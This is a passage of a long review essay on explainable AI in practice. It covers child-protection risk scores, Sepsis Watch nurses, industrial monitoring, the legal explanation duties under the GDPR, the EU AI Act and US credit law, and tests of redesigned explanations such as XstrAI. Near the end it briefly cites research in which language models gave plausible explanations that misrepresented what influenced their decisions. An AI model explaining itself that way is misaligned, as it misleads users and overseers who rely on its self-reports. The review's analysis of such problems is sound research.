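Staff's theories about the score were often, but not always, right. Many believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered the score. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Staff who were not given an explanation still formed their own, and these were harder for the county to correct.

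Some evidence suggests that staff coped well anyway. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions the county's staff made when the tool gave erroneous scores. Kawakami and colleagues call its finding encouraging because staff could detect and override faulty recommendations. Their own observations suggest that screeners did this by checking each score against facts the model lacked.

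#### Pressure to agree

Allegheny County DHS (2024), which runs the service, says screeners always keep discretion over how to use the score. But staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode high scores, and some felt they had exceeded an unstated limit. Some said they occasionally agreed with a score against their own judgement. Staff also had to write a justification for each override, and those who used it to criticise the tool sometimes got a reply explaining why the score was correct.

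A researcher who looked only at the records might count such agreement as trust in the tool, or as overreliance. Better explanations would not remove the pressure to agree, but they might make an override easier to defend, as staff themselves suggested.

In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of the workers ideas for a redesigned screen. Eight considered a list of factors the model had and had not used, and six of them found it helpful. One supervisor said that if the main factors were irrelevant to a case, the list would be evidence for an override. All eight who considered a screen that let them remove people or records from the calculation expected it to help.

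Comparison with similar past cases got a more mixed response. Six of nine thought it at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." This supervisor rejected the assumption that another family's history is relevant to this one, so better examples would not have helped. These are opinions about sketches, and both the interviews with professionals and the fraud experiment give reason to doubt that explanations people like will improve their decisions.

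The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* instead presents the tool as a successful example of human-centred design and partly credits the agency's leadership. The centre's researchers develop tools of this kind, so they have an interest in a favourable verdict. Kawakami and colleagues' study doesn't show that the tool failed either. It covered 13 workers at one office and documented how staff used and experienced the tool, without measuring whether children were safer.

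### A later trial of a similar score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) did measure what happened to children, in another county that used a related tool from the same centre. They randomly assigned 4,681 reports so that child-protection teams could consult a risk score for some families but not others. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and came without a list of reasons.

Among children whose reports came with the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the teams apparently investigated more of the families who needed it. Their discussion notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to information that complemented it, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases.

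This is strong evidence that a prediction can help professionals without an explanation on the screen. The county also differed from Allegheny in ways that matter in sociotechnical theory. Teams were free to ignore the score, and about five people discussed each report together. Grimon and Mills also say that the workers understood what information the algorithm used, so they had some explanation of the model in general but none for individual scores.

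Any of these differences could have contributed, but the trial varied only access to the score. It can't show whether the score would have helped less with mandatory thresholds and monthly meetings about overrides, or more with a list of factors.

### Nurses who explained Sepsis Watch

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs early treatment. In 2016, Duke University's health system assembled a team to build Sepsis Watch, which uses a neural network to identify patients at risk. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, studied its development in the emergency department and warned that excitement about AI distracts from the mundane work of fitting a tool into a hospital.

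The hospital's rapid response nurses did much of that work, passing the tool's warnings to doctors. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion and asked why the system had singled out a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had a risk score but no explanation for it. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she recalled.

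The nurses developed other ways to make the warnings acceptable. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins found that the nurses managed the professional hierarchy between themselves and doctors, and thought strategically about how to communicate a score. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with Sarro and a programme manager, adds that nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call all this repair work because the tool had disrupted the usual flow of information and authority. They note that such work often goes unseen and undervalued.

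A feature attribution might have helped Sarro answer a doctor who asked why, but it would not have helped her decide when to call, or how to tell a senior doctor that software had flagged one of that doctor's own patients. A hospital that bought the same software but left out the nurses' role could get a very different result.

Successful repair work doesn't prove that patients benefited, since nurses could have become skilled at persuading doctors to act on poor warnings. The accounts also describe the tool's early years, and experienced staff may now need much less persuading. On independence, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) states that Duke Health paid to develop the tool and that outside foundations funded Data & Society's evaluation.

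### Explanation as shared work

In Allegheny County and at Duke, people worked out or supplied explanations together because the software gave them none. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that organisations should plan for this. The chapter draws on two industrial cases first published in 2020 and 2023.

The clearer example is a manufacturer that monitors pumps for its customers. Its software detects unusual patterns in sensor readings, and employees have to find out what the patterns mean.

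1. A data analyst works out which combination of readings made the software report a pattern.
2. Service technicians, sometimes with the engineers who design the pumps, judge whether it indicates a fault or a rare but normal event.
3. If there is a problem, the team acts to protect the customer's system.
4. Where they understand the cause, they add a rule to a simpler program, which will be able to display its reason the next time.

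None of these people could have fully explained the pattern alone, because the analyst knows the data and the technician knows the pump. Even if a tool gave each of them a perfect chart, someone would still have to combine what they know. The customer may then need a person to explain what the result means they should do about the pump.

Herrmann concludes from this that managers have to allow time for explanations within normal working hours, and that staff need to know when they may pause their work to look for one. Staff also need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge an output. In Allegheny County, the meetings about overrides gave staff the opposite impression.

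In the other case, managers and plant operators at a car manufacturer disagreed about who should be able to adjust a system for predicting equipment faults. During testing, the system produced many false warnings, and operators had to inspect the machinery each time. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the warnings because they feared that other employees would manipulate the software to avoid maintenance work, for instance by changing the warning thresholds. Operators replied that key users would know too little about the individual machines. Both concerns are sensible. A similar fear of manipulation led Allegheny County to keep its staff uninformed.

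Herrmann's evidence supports his description of what explanation involves, but it is weaker evidence that teamwork is worthwhile. The car manufacturer's case rests on company documents and four in-depth interviews, partly about options the firm was still discussing. Neither case compares breakdowns or costs under different arrangements. Meetings between analysts and technicians are expensive, and for a cheap pump it might be better to send someone to look at it.

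### Combining experiments with observation

The studies differ in what the researchers controlled and how much of the workplace they kept.

| Study | What varied | How much of the workplace remained |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud review | The explanation, at random | A realistic screen, with each person deciding alone |
| Cardiac monitoring | Doctors decided before and after seeing the tool | Real specialists and records, but past cases on paper |
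| Allegheny County | Nothing | Live calls, colleagues and managers |
| Sepsis Watch | Nothing that researchers controlled | A working hospital |
| Child-protection trial | Access to the score, at random | Working teams and real families |

Random assignment lets Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the explanations. In Allegheny County, no staff had a list of factors, so nobody can say how much one would have helped them. The cardiac study shows what happened when doctors saw the tool, but every doctor received the prediction and the factors together, so the study can't separate their effects.

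Participants in the fraud experiment could look up only the data on the screen, which described the same case the model had scored. By contrast, screeners in Allegheny County knew that a father was in jail, and a cardiologist knew that a device had been reprogrammed. An explanation is more useful to people with such outside knowledge because they can use it to decide which of the model's inputs to doubt. The fraud study found no gain from explanations, which is therefore good evidence about reviewers who have the same information as the model, but weaker evidence about people who know more, such as a social worker who has just spoken to the family.

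The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. In both the fraud and cardiac studies, people felt surer or better supported without any clear change in the quality or direction of their decisions. In child protection, cardiology and pump maintenance, professionals checked the output against their own knowledge. The child-protection trial also found benefits even though workers did not follow the score mechanically. It is therefore unlikely that people simply obey the software, although the pressure in Allegheny County shows that an organisation can make workers comply when the software alone would not.

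None of these studies randomly assigned explanations within a working organisation. The child-protection trial suggests this would be feasible. An agency could give every team the score, add a list of factors for half the teams, and independently give half more time and an easier way to override the score. Comparing the four groups would show whether the list helps, and whether it helps only when people have the time and authority to use it.

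## What the law requires explanations to do for affected people

Fraud analysts and nurses get an explanation tool if their employer thinks it is worth having. People who are refused a loan get an explanation only if the bank chooses to give one or a law requires it. Several laws require one, but they differ in who receives the explanation and what it must achieve.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Purpose | Standard | Status in December 2026 |
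|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person an automated decision concerns | To express a view on the decision and contest it | A concise, intelligible account of how the company actually used the person's data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | To interpret the output and use it properly | Complete, correct instructions that the organisation can understand | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
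| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person a decision affects | To exercise their rights, according to the Act's preamble | A clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Applies since August 2026, but existing systems appear exempt |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The refused applicant | To expose discrimination and help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit | The specific, principal reasons | In force |

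### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make them if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. It must then at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, and scholars argued for years about whether people actually had that right.

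The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that it does. A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that, according to the Vienna court that referred the case, indicated very good credit. The explanation was short and simple, but it apparently described a different result from the one that led the operator to refuse her.

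The judges ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to make clear which of her data it had used, however complicated the calculation. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

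An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that are given the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. A specialist would need material like this to verify a score, but most customers could not do much with it.

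The Court of Justice did not give CK a general right to all the information. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

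An explanation must therefore be both accurate and readable, but the person who receives it can usually judge only whether it is readable. CK had reason to be suspicious because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a poor score with the same account of equal weighting, she might never have questioned the explanation.

The right also depends on how much of the decision the computer makes. A credit agency could argue that it only supplies a number and that the phone company decides. The law firm Arthur Cox's guide *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA largely closed off this argument. Scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The right may still not cover an applicant whose loan officer really weighs the whole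 file and often overrules the score.

The minimum rights in Article 22 do not include suspending the decision while a person challenges it. Suspension would do little for a refused loan applicant, who needs a new decision, but it would help a great deal if, like Bauserman in Michigan, the person was still protesting when an agency took his tax refund.

### What the AI Act's new dates change

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer".

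Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't require every provider to add a tool such as SHAP, and it doesn't directly entitle loan applicants to anything.

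Article 86 of the AI Act lets affected people ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI system does not have to make the decision alone, so Article 86 could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer made the final choice.

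In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

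The Digital Omnibus on AI does not postpone Article 86 by name. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the new dates cover only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Austrian social ministry gave consumers the same date before the amendment, in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025).

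Few applicants, if any, can use Article 86 yet, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that the legislators would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it.

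The second obstacle, Article 111(2), is harder to get around. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, the Act's duties apply to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the provision means a bank with a credit model launched in 2025 owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until someone substantially redesigns the model after December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nothing changes. An applicant whom a bank refuses today would do better to rely on the GDPR.

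Even once it takes effect, Article 86 will apply only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published an analysis arguing that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. But the article could still matter for decisions in which people take a real part, as they do with many of the systems discussed earlier. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This goes further than the article's wording, which requires only a clear and meaningful explanation.

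### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision, so no one has to establish how much the loan officer contributed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

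The reasons can still be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons for a low credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Here is an invented scorecard on which more points are better:

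| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 40 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 36 | 25 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 15 | **25** |
| Shortfall against those who only just passed | **16** | 10 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason and the second gives income, even though the applicant and the score are the same. Shapley values also depend on a comparison group. A lender can list both factors when there are only two, but if a model has 50 inputs, the choice of method can determine which four the applicant hears about.

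The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific reasons for their decisions. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason from the regulation's sample list if it doesn't reflect the real one.

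The circulars were nonbinding guidance. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice as part of a general retreat from guidance, so either circular is now weak authority. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and does not depend on the circulars.

### What the two Shapley contributions would leave out

In the loan example, the model estimated an applicant's risk of default at 0.70, against an average of 0.30. Income contributed 0.175 to the difference and debt 0.225. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 0.50 and sends this applicant the two contributions.

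That would probably not satisfy the GDPR. The applicant would learn that the bank had used income and debt, which is part of what the European judges require. But the applicant would not learn where the limit was, what the numbers were being compared with, or what different data would have changed. The judges have not ruled on SHAP, and a court might accept the numbers as part of a fuller explanation. A letter such as this one, with invented figures, would have a better chance:

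> Our computer refused your application because it estimated your risk of default at 70%, and our limit is 50%. It used only your income and your existing debts, which we recorded as £14,000. If your debts had been £8,000 and your income the same, your estimated risk would have been under the limit. If our figures are wrong or you disagree, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

The letter does not mention either contribution. To write the third sentence, the bank would have to run the model again with less debt.

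If a loan officer made the final decision, Article 86 would instead require the bank to explain that the officer saw the score, how much it counted, and whether the officer had reasons of their own. Software can't calculate any of this from the model, because it depends on how the bank organises the work.

Article 13 would not require the bank to send the applicant anything. It would give the bank information about the model's accuracy, which SHAP omits, but the loan officer would benefit only if the bank passed it on.

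The contributions are most useful for the American notice. A lender could use them to select debt and income as the principal reasons, and state those reasons in words such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". The notice would not need to include the numbers. This is the easiest of the four standards for a feature attribution to meet, partly because it requires so little detail.

### Nine legal experts judge technical explanations

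In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge the kind of explanations developers produce. They contacted about 30 specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaire responses, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts took the role of a bank's legal consultant. The bank used a model trained on German credit data to refuse loans, and it had to explain each refusal to an ordinary customer. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole, plus two of three local explanations:

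- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one giving the basis for the refusal and the other a change that would reverse it.

They judged explanations for two customers the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The researchers then grouped the written and spoken answers into themes.

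The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They thought least of the global SHAP chart, which contained nothing about the customer's own case. One suspected it was misleading, because it could suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The experts were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the individual SHAP chart to contest the refusal. Most thought this chart inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

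A small majority of the experts thought the counterfactuals were suitable for contesting a decision, but the experts did not consider them adequate for checking whether it was lawful either. One said the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", since it showed how to improve and reapply, but did not help anyone assess discrimination. Martens and colleagues' example of an applicant whom the model would have approved if she had been a man illustrates the same weakness. Opinions on the rules ranged from not at all helpful to very helpful.

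State and colleagues could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. The experts judged an explanation's legality mainly by whether it helped people exercise their rights. One interviewee observed that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make.

The experts gave similar answers whether or not the model had been right about the customer. That is reasonable for someone assessing a general format. But an explanation meant to help people contest decisions should be most useful when the decision is wrong, and the experts' answers give no evidence that these explanations were more useful in those cases.

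The study shows how a few specialists reason, but State and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show what most lawyers think. Only four of the nine experts saw the rules. The experts also had to imagine what an average customer would understand, and no customers took part. Their own difficulty is more direct evidence than these guesses, because a chart that confuses a specialist in automated decisions will probably confuse many applicants.

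### Can people contest what they do not understand?

One expert wrote of the SHAP charts that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Another, in an interview, cared most about having an efficient procedure, whether or not people could understand the rules. State and colleagues argue instead that a person must understand how the model works and why it reached the decision before they can contest it. The Court of Justice is closer to their view, reasoning that the right to contest would not fully serve its purpose if people could not first understand the reasons for a decision.

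The disagreement shrinks when we consider what the applicant has to understand. Someone who sees "debt" at the top of a SHAP chart may not know what 0.225 means but may know that they repaid a loan last month. They can send the bank a statement, and a competent reviewer can correct the file. They have then contested the decision successfully while understanding almost nothing of the explanation except that debt counted against them.

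This works when the applicant's data is wrong, but much less well when the model is unfair, because the data may all be correct. To argue that a model penalises people from one district, an applicant would need to know how it treats other people, which even a perfect explanation of their own refusal would not show. A regulator or consumer group with access to many cases is better placed to argue this.

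### Service to affected people or formal compliance

Supporters of legal duties can cite Bhatt and colleagues' study, in which organisations offered affected people little when no law required it. A bank that must by law explain a refusal has to ask its developers for an explanation the applicant can read. The European ruling also makes it harder for organisations to use complexity or trade secrets as a reason not to explain.

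The opposing worry is that companies will produce a document that doesn't help the reader. Some interviewees in State and colleagues' study saw conflicts between the bank's interests and the customer's, and one said that companies would not want to reveal more than necessary. Dun & Bradstreet's account of "equal weighting" shows how little a brief, readable answer can convey. In the experiment with student developers, tying grades to the policy led the students to include more of the required facts but did not make their writing noticeably plainer.

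Both positions are partly right, depending on the duty. An official can quickly check whether a letter names the data used and gives an address for complaints, so companies have good reason to include both, and both are useful even in a badly written letter. It is harder to check whether the letter is intelligible. The GDPR requires it to be, so a complete letter that its reader cannot follow does not meet the standard, but enforcing this properly would mean finding out how well readers understand such letters.

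Enforcement can also be very slow, and most people would not pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her sufficient information, and that decision became final. The enforcement authority then decided that the company had done enough, though it had sent her nothing further. The European ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after the first decision, and returned the case to Vienna.

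### Legal standards and actual success

Legal texts set out what companies owe people, but they don't show how many people understand the explanations they receive or get a wrong decision changed. Court cases don't show this either, because they over-represent people with the persistence and legal help to sue and leave out those who misread a letter and give up. Even counterfactual explanations, the kind the European judges suggested, can mislead people, as they did in Xuan and colleagues' interviews.

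An invented example shows which figures would be needed. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people and half of them understand its letter.

| | Number | Share who contest | Share of those who win | Decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who understand | 500 | 30% | 60% | 90 |
| People who do not | 500 | 10% | 40% | 20 |

The bank corrects 110 of its 1,000 mistakes. If it wrote a letter that everyone understood, and those who hadn't understood the old one then behaved like those who had, it would correct 180. It would also correct 180 if it kept the old letter but reviewed complaints carefully enough that 90% of the 200 people who contested won. With these numbers, the expert who cared most about procedure and the judges who insisted on understanding would have equally good remedies. In practice, one remedy could be much better, and a regulator could find out which by requiring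 lenders to report how many refused applicants ask for reasons, how many contest the decision and how many succeed.

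## Tests of ways to improve the fit

A lender can rewrite its refusal letters or review complaints more carefully without changing its explanation software. Researchers have also proposed that designers find out what people need before building a tool, adapt the explanation to its reader, change the work so that people need less explanation, or choose a model that people can read directly. Tests of these remedies have measured very different things.

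| Remedy | Test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Studying needs in the workplace | Before and after at two companies, with the researchers helping to design the changes | How many staff used the AI |
| Studying needs on paper | 13 employees of one firm | How many needs they wrote down |
| Text adapted to the reader | Automatic checks, AI judges and 15 people | Match with the explanation data, and ratings |
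| A chatbot that corrects misreadings | Random assignment of 316 people | Understanding of an explanation |
| Limits on where an opaque model acts | A case study of one public agency | How the agency managed the risk |
| Directly readable models | An experiment with 119 practitioners | Correct answers about a model and its data |

Only the chatbot and the readable models faced questions with right and wrong answers, and neither test asked people to decide real cases.

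### Finding out needs in the workplace

In *Why Social Computing Is So Hard*, Ackerman describes a gap between "what we know we must support socially and what we can support technically". He was writing about software for people who work together. People constantly adjust to one another, but software is rigid. A loan officer can see that an applicant is confused and start again with an example, while an explanation screen shows everyone the same chart.

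No design closes this gap for good, because people's needs keep changing. Ackerman wanted to understand the gap well enough to choose where to act. A designer can then make what he calls a first-order approximation, a practical fix that solves part of the problem and has known drawbacks. Another option is a palliative, such as training, which changes what people know or expect without changing the system.

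Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a procedure in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*. The procedure covers three technical topics (data, model and explanations) and three social ones (trust, whether people can act on an explanation, and the organisation's values). Each topic has a few starter questions, mostly from documents that companies already use, such as model cards.

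1. Researchers watch people at work, identify the problem and match it to a topic.
2. They gather a first understanding of every topic through interviews, workshops and documents.
3. They return to a topic whenever a finding elsewhere changes the picture.
4. They stop when further questions produce nothing new, and recommend changes.

Ehsan and colleagues developed the procedure partly at a technology company that had spent $5 million on "Kuro", an AI system that recommends prices for sales typically worth $500,000 to $2 million. Kuro had a reported accuracy of 90% and showed sellers a confidence level and the three main factors behind each price. Only 10% of the sellers used it. Junior sellers thought it "godlike" and avoided it because they didn't feel able to disagree with it. Senior sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. Anyone who overrode a price faced audits, and the explanations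 gave sellers nothing to act on.

Sellers wanted to know how their colleagues had handled similar recommendations. The researchers first tested this with a simple shared spreadsheet where sellers recorded whether they had accepted a borderline price, and briefly why. Within a week it had over 400 entries, and use of Kuro had risen to 42%. The company then put the same kind of information on Kuro's screen, and use reached 87%.

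The researchers applied the finished procedure at a cybersecurity company, where about 2% of staff used "Atlas", an AI system that helps analysts find firewall openings that people have forgotten to close. The company had fired an analyst for following one of Atlas's mistaken recommendations, and her colleagues knew the story. This time the screen gained a record of past decisions and their outcomes, managers renegotiated liability with the vendor, and the company revised its training. Use rose to 93% within a month and averaged 94% over the next four. (In a further case, a prototype that analyses patients' Facebook posts for mental health clinicians, the researchers proposed changes but report no such figures.)

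These increases are too large to be ordinary fluctuation, and much of what caused them was outside the model. A more faithful feature attribution would not have shown a junior seller what a senior colleague did last month, or protected an analyst from dismissal. The cases support the sociotechnical claim that people may ignore a good tool because of how the work around it is organised.

They are weaker evidence that decisions improved. If Atlas's reported accuracy of 92% held in daily use, 80 of every 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. An analyst could accept anywhere from none of those 80, by ignoring Atlas, to all of them, by always following it. Ehsan and colleagues report that analysts' trust became better calibrated, but they base this on interviews, surveys and workshops, and did not count accepted mistakes. Neither company had a comparison group. At the cybersecurity firm, several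 changes happened at once, so the effect of the new screen can't be separated from that of the new liability terms.

The procedure also appears to have left intended users out of some steps. Kuro's sellers gave interviews and helped design the new screen, but none are listed among the 28 people at each workshop that chose the six topics. The listed roles were engineers, data scientists, managers, executives and user researchers. Later, 23 people judged whether the procedure was useful, and the list of their jobs includes no security analysts. They praised it for revealing blind spots and bringing departments together, though some worried that nobody would take responsibility for each topic.

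### Collecting needs from a written description

In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2027; preprint November 2026), Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues tried a method that a team could use before it has a prototype. Software designers often write "use cases", tables that set out step by step what a user does and how the system responds. The researchers asked 13 employees of the German company Avacon Netz to read 12 of these tables and note beside each step anything they would want explained.

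Half the tables described Microsoft Teams, which the staff knew well. The others described Envilio, an electrical grid design program the company had only recently introduced. The notes contained 153 explanation needs, 105 of them about Envilio, even though its tables had slightly fewer steps. Of the 153 needs, 67 concerned how the system behaves, 52 concerned how to operate it, and only one concerned the look of the screen, which a use case hardly describes. Two researchers independently sorted the notes and agreed on 76% of them, so most of the notes were reasonably clear.

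Burgath and colleagues compare their count with earlier studies that used the same categories. The hourly rates below are calculated from their approximate figures.

| Method | Needs per person | Minutes | Needs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking up use cases | 12 | 45 | 16 |
| Interviews | 12 | 34 | 21 |
| Focus groups, one study | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Focus groups, another study | 5 | 54 | 6 |

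Interviews produce about 11 needs per hour of work, counting both the interviewer's time and the interviewee's. They look fastest only when the interviewer's time is left out. Use cases are therefore a quick way to get a long list. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different people and software.

A long list may also contain needs that would never arise in practice. The participants had just heard an introduction to explanation needs and had an empty box beside every step, which encourages people to write something. Burgath and colleagues plan to check whether the needs appear in real use. For now, they cite a related study of usability problems, in which experts inspected use cases and other people tried the software while thinking aloud. Of all the types of problem found, 24% were found by both methods, 34% only in the trial and 42% only by inspection. The inspection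 found only about 41% of the types that the trial revealed, so reading use cases can't replace watching people use the software.

The method also misses anyone who does not read the table. If a loan officer operates the system, the use case may include the refused applicant only as a file the officer handles. To include applicants, the designers would have to write a separate use case for receiving and contesting a refusal, and ask applicants to mark it up. The 13 employees all had technical backgrounds, so we can't tell from the study how well that would work.

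### Text written for different readers

Patients and data scientists want different things from an explanation, and a language model can write for each. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that turns one set of SHAP values into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. A fixed record holds the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP values. One language-model program plans the text, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back for revision up to twice.

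The researchers tested XstrAI on models that predict diabetes and stroke. They used a separate language model to extract from the finished texts whether each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk, then compared the results with the SHAP values. The table compares XstrAI with a much simpler method, a single instruction to a language model to write for a given reader.

| Text | Direction of effects preserved (1 is perfect) | School grade needed to read it |
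|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 1.000 | 17.1 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.698 | 12.1 |
| Single instruction to Gemma, for patients | 0.991 | 10.4 |
| Single instruction to Qwen, for patients | 0.992 | 12.8 |

XstrAI's patient texts failed to preserve the direction of about three in ten factors, while the simple method preserved the direction of nearly all of them. Writing plainly for patients does not explain the loss, since one of the simple method's versions was easier to read than XstrAI's. All the patient texts also scored well above the eighth-grade reading level in the policy given to the student developers, though the readability formula is crude.

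The score doesn't distinguish a text that omits the direction of a factor's effect from one that reverses it, although an omission may be harmless and a reversal could mislead a patient badly. Musicco and colleagues show a reversal that the checking program caught. A draft for a stroke case listed all the main factors under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, but two of them, hypertension and gender, had lowered the model's score.

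XstrAI also deliberately reorders the factors. In its patient texts, factors a person can change, such as body mass index, move up by 0.62 places on average, and factors like age move down. This may help patients who want to know what to do, but it could also lead them to believe that their weight was the main reason for a score that depended mostly on their age. A text could avoid this by separating "what counted most" from "what you may be able to change".

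Three AI judges nevertheless ranked XstrAI's patient texts above every rival's, including the simple versions that preserved the directions. They also matched every XstrAI text to its intended reader. So AI judges can consider a text well suited to its audience even when it describes the model less accurately.

The human test can't settle the matter because the five people from each group rated only the XstrAI texts written for them, with no other version for comparison. The lay participants gave the texts 4.2 out of 5 for understanding, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. Ratings of this kind are common in the field. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to a program for building models without programming, and had ten novices and ten experts try them. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher, and experts more often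 found them incomplete. They conclude that explanations improved users' confidence, but every participant had explanations, so there was no baseline for measuring an improvement. As the chess experiment showed, people can also be just as satisfied with explanations that don't help them as with ones that do.

Anyone can compare XstrAI's text with the SHAP values, but there is no such record to compare when a language model explains its own answer or writes out its reasoning. Musicco and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave plausible explanations that misrepresented what had influenced their decisions.

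How much this matters depends on whether readers can check the text themselves. In Cohen and colleagues' study, a language model's explanations helped students with law school questions, where they could check each step of the argument. A sound argument helps even if the model reached its answer some other way. A patient reading about a stroke score has nothing to check the text against, and is more like the participants in Marusich and colleagues' study, who relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate.

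### A guide that corrects misreadings

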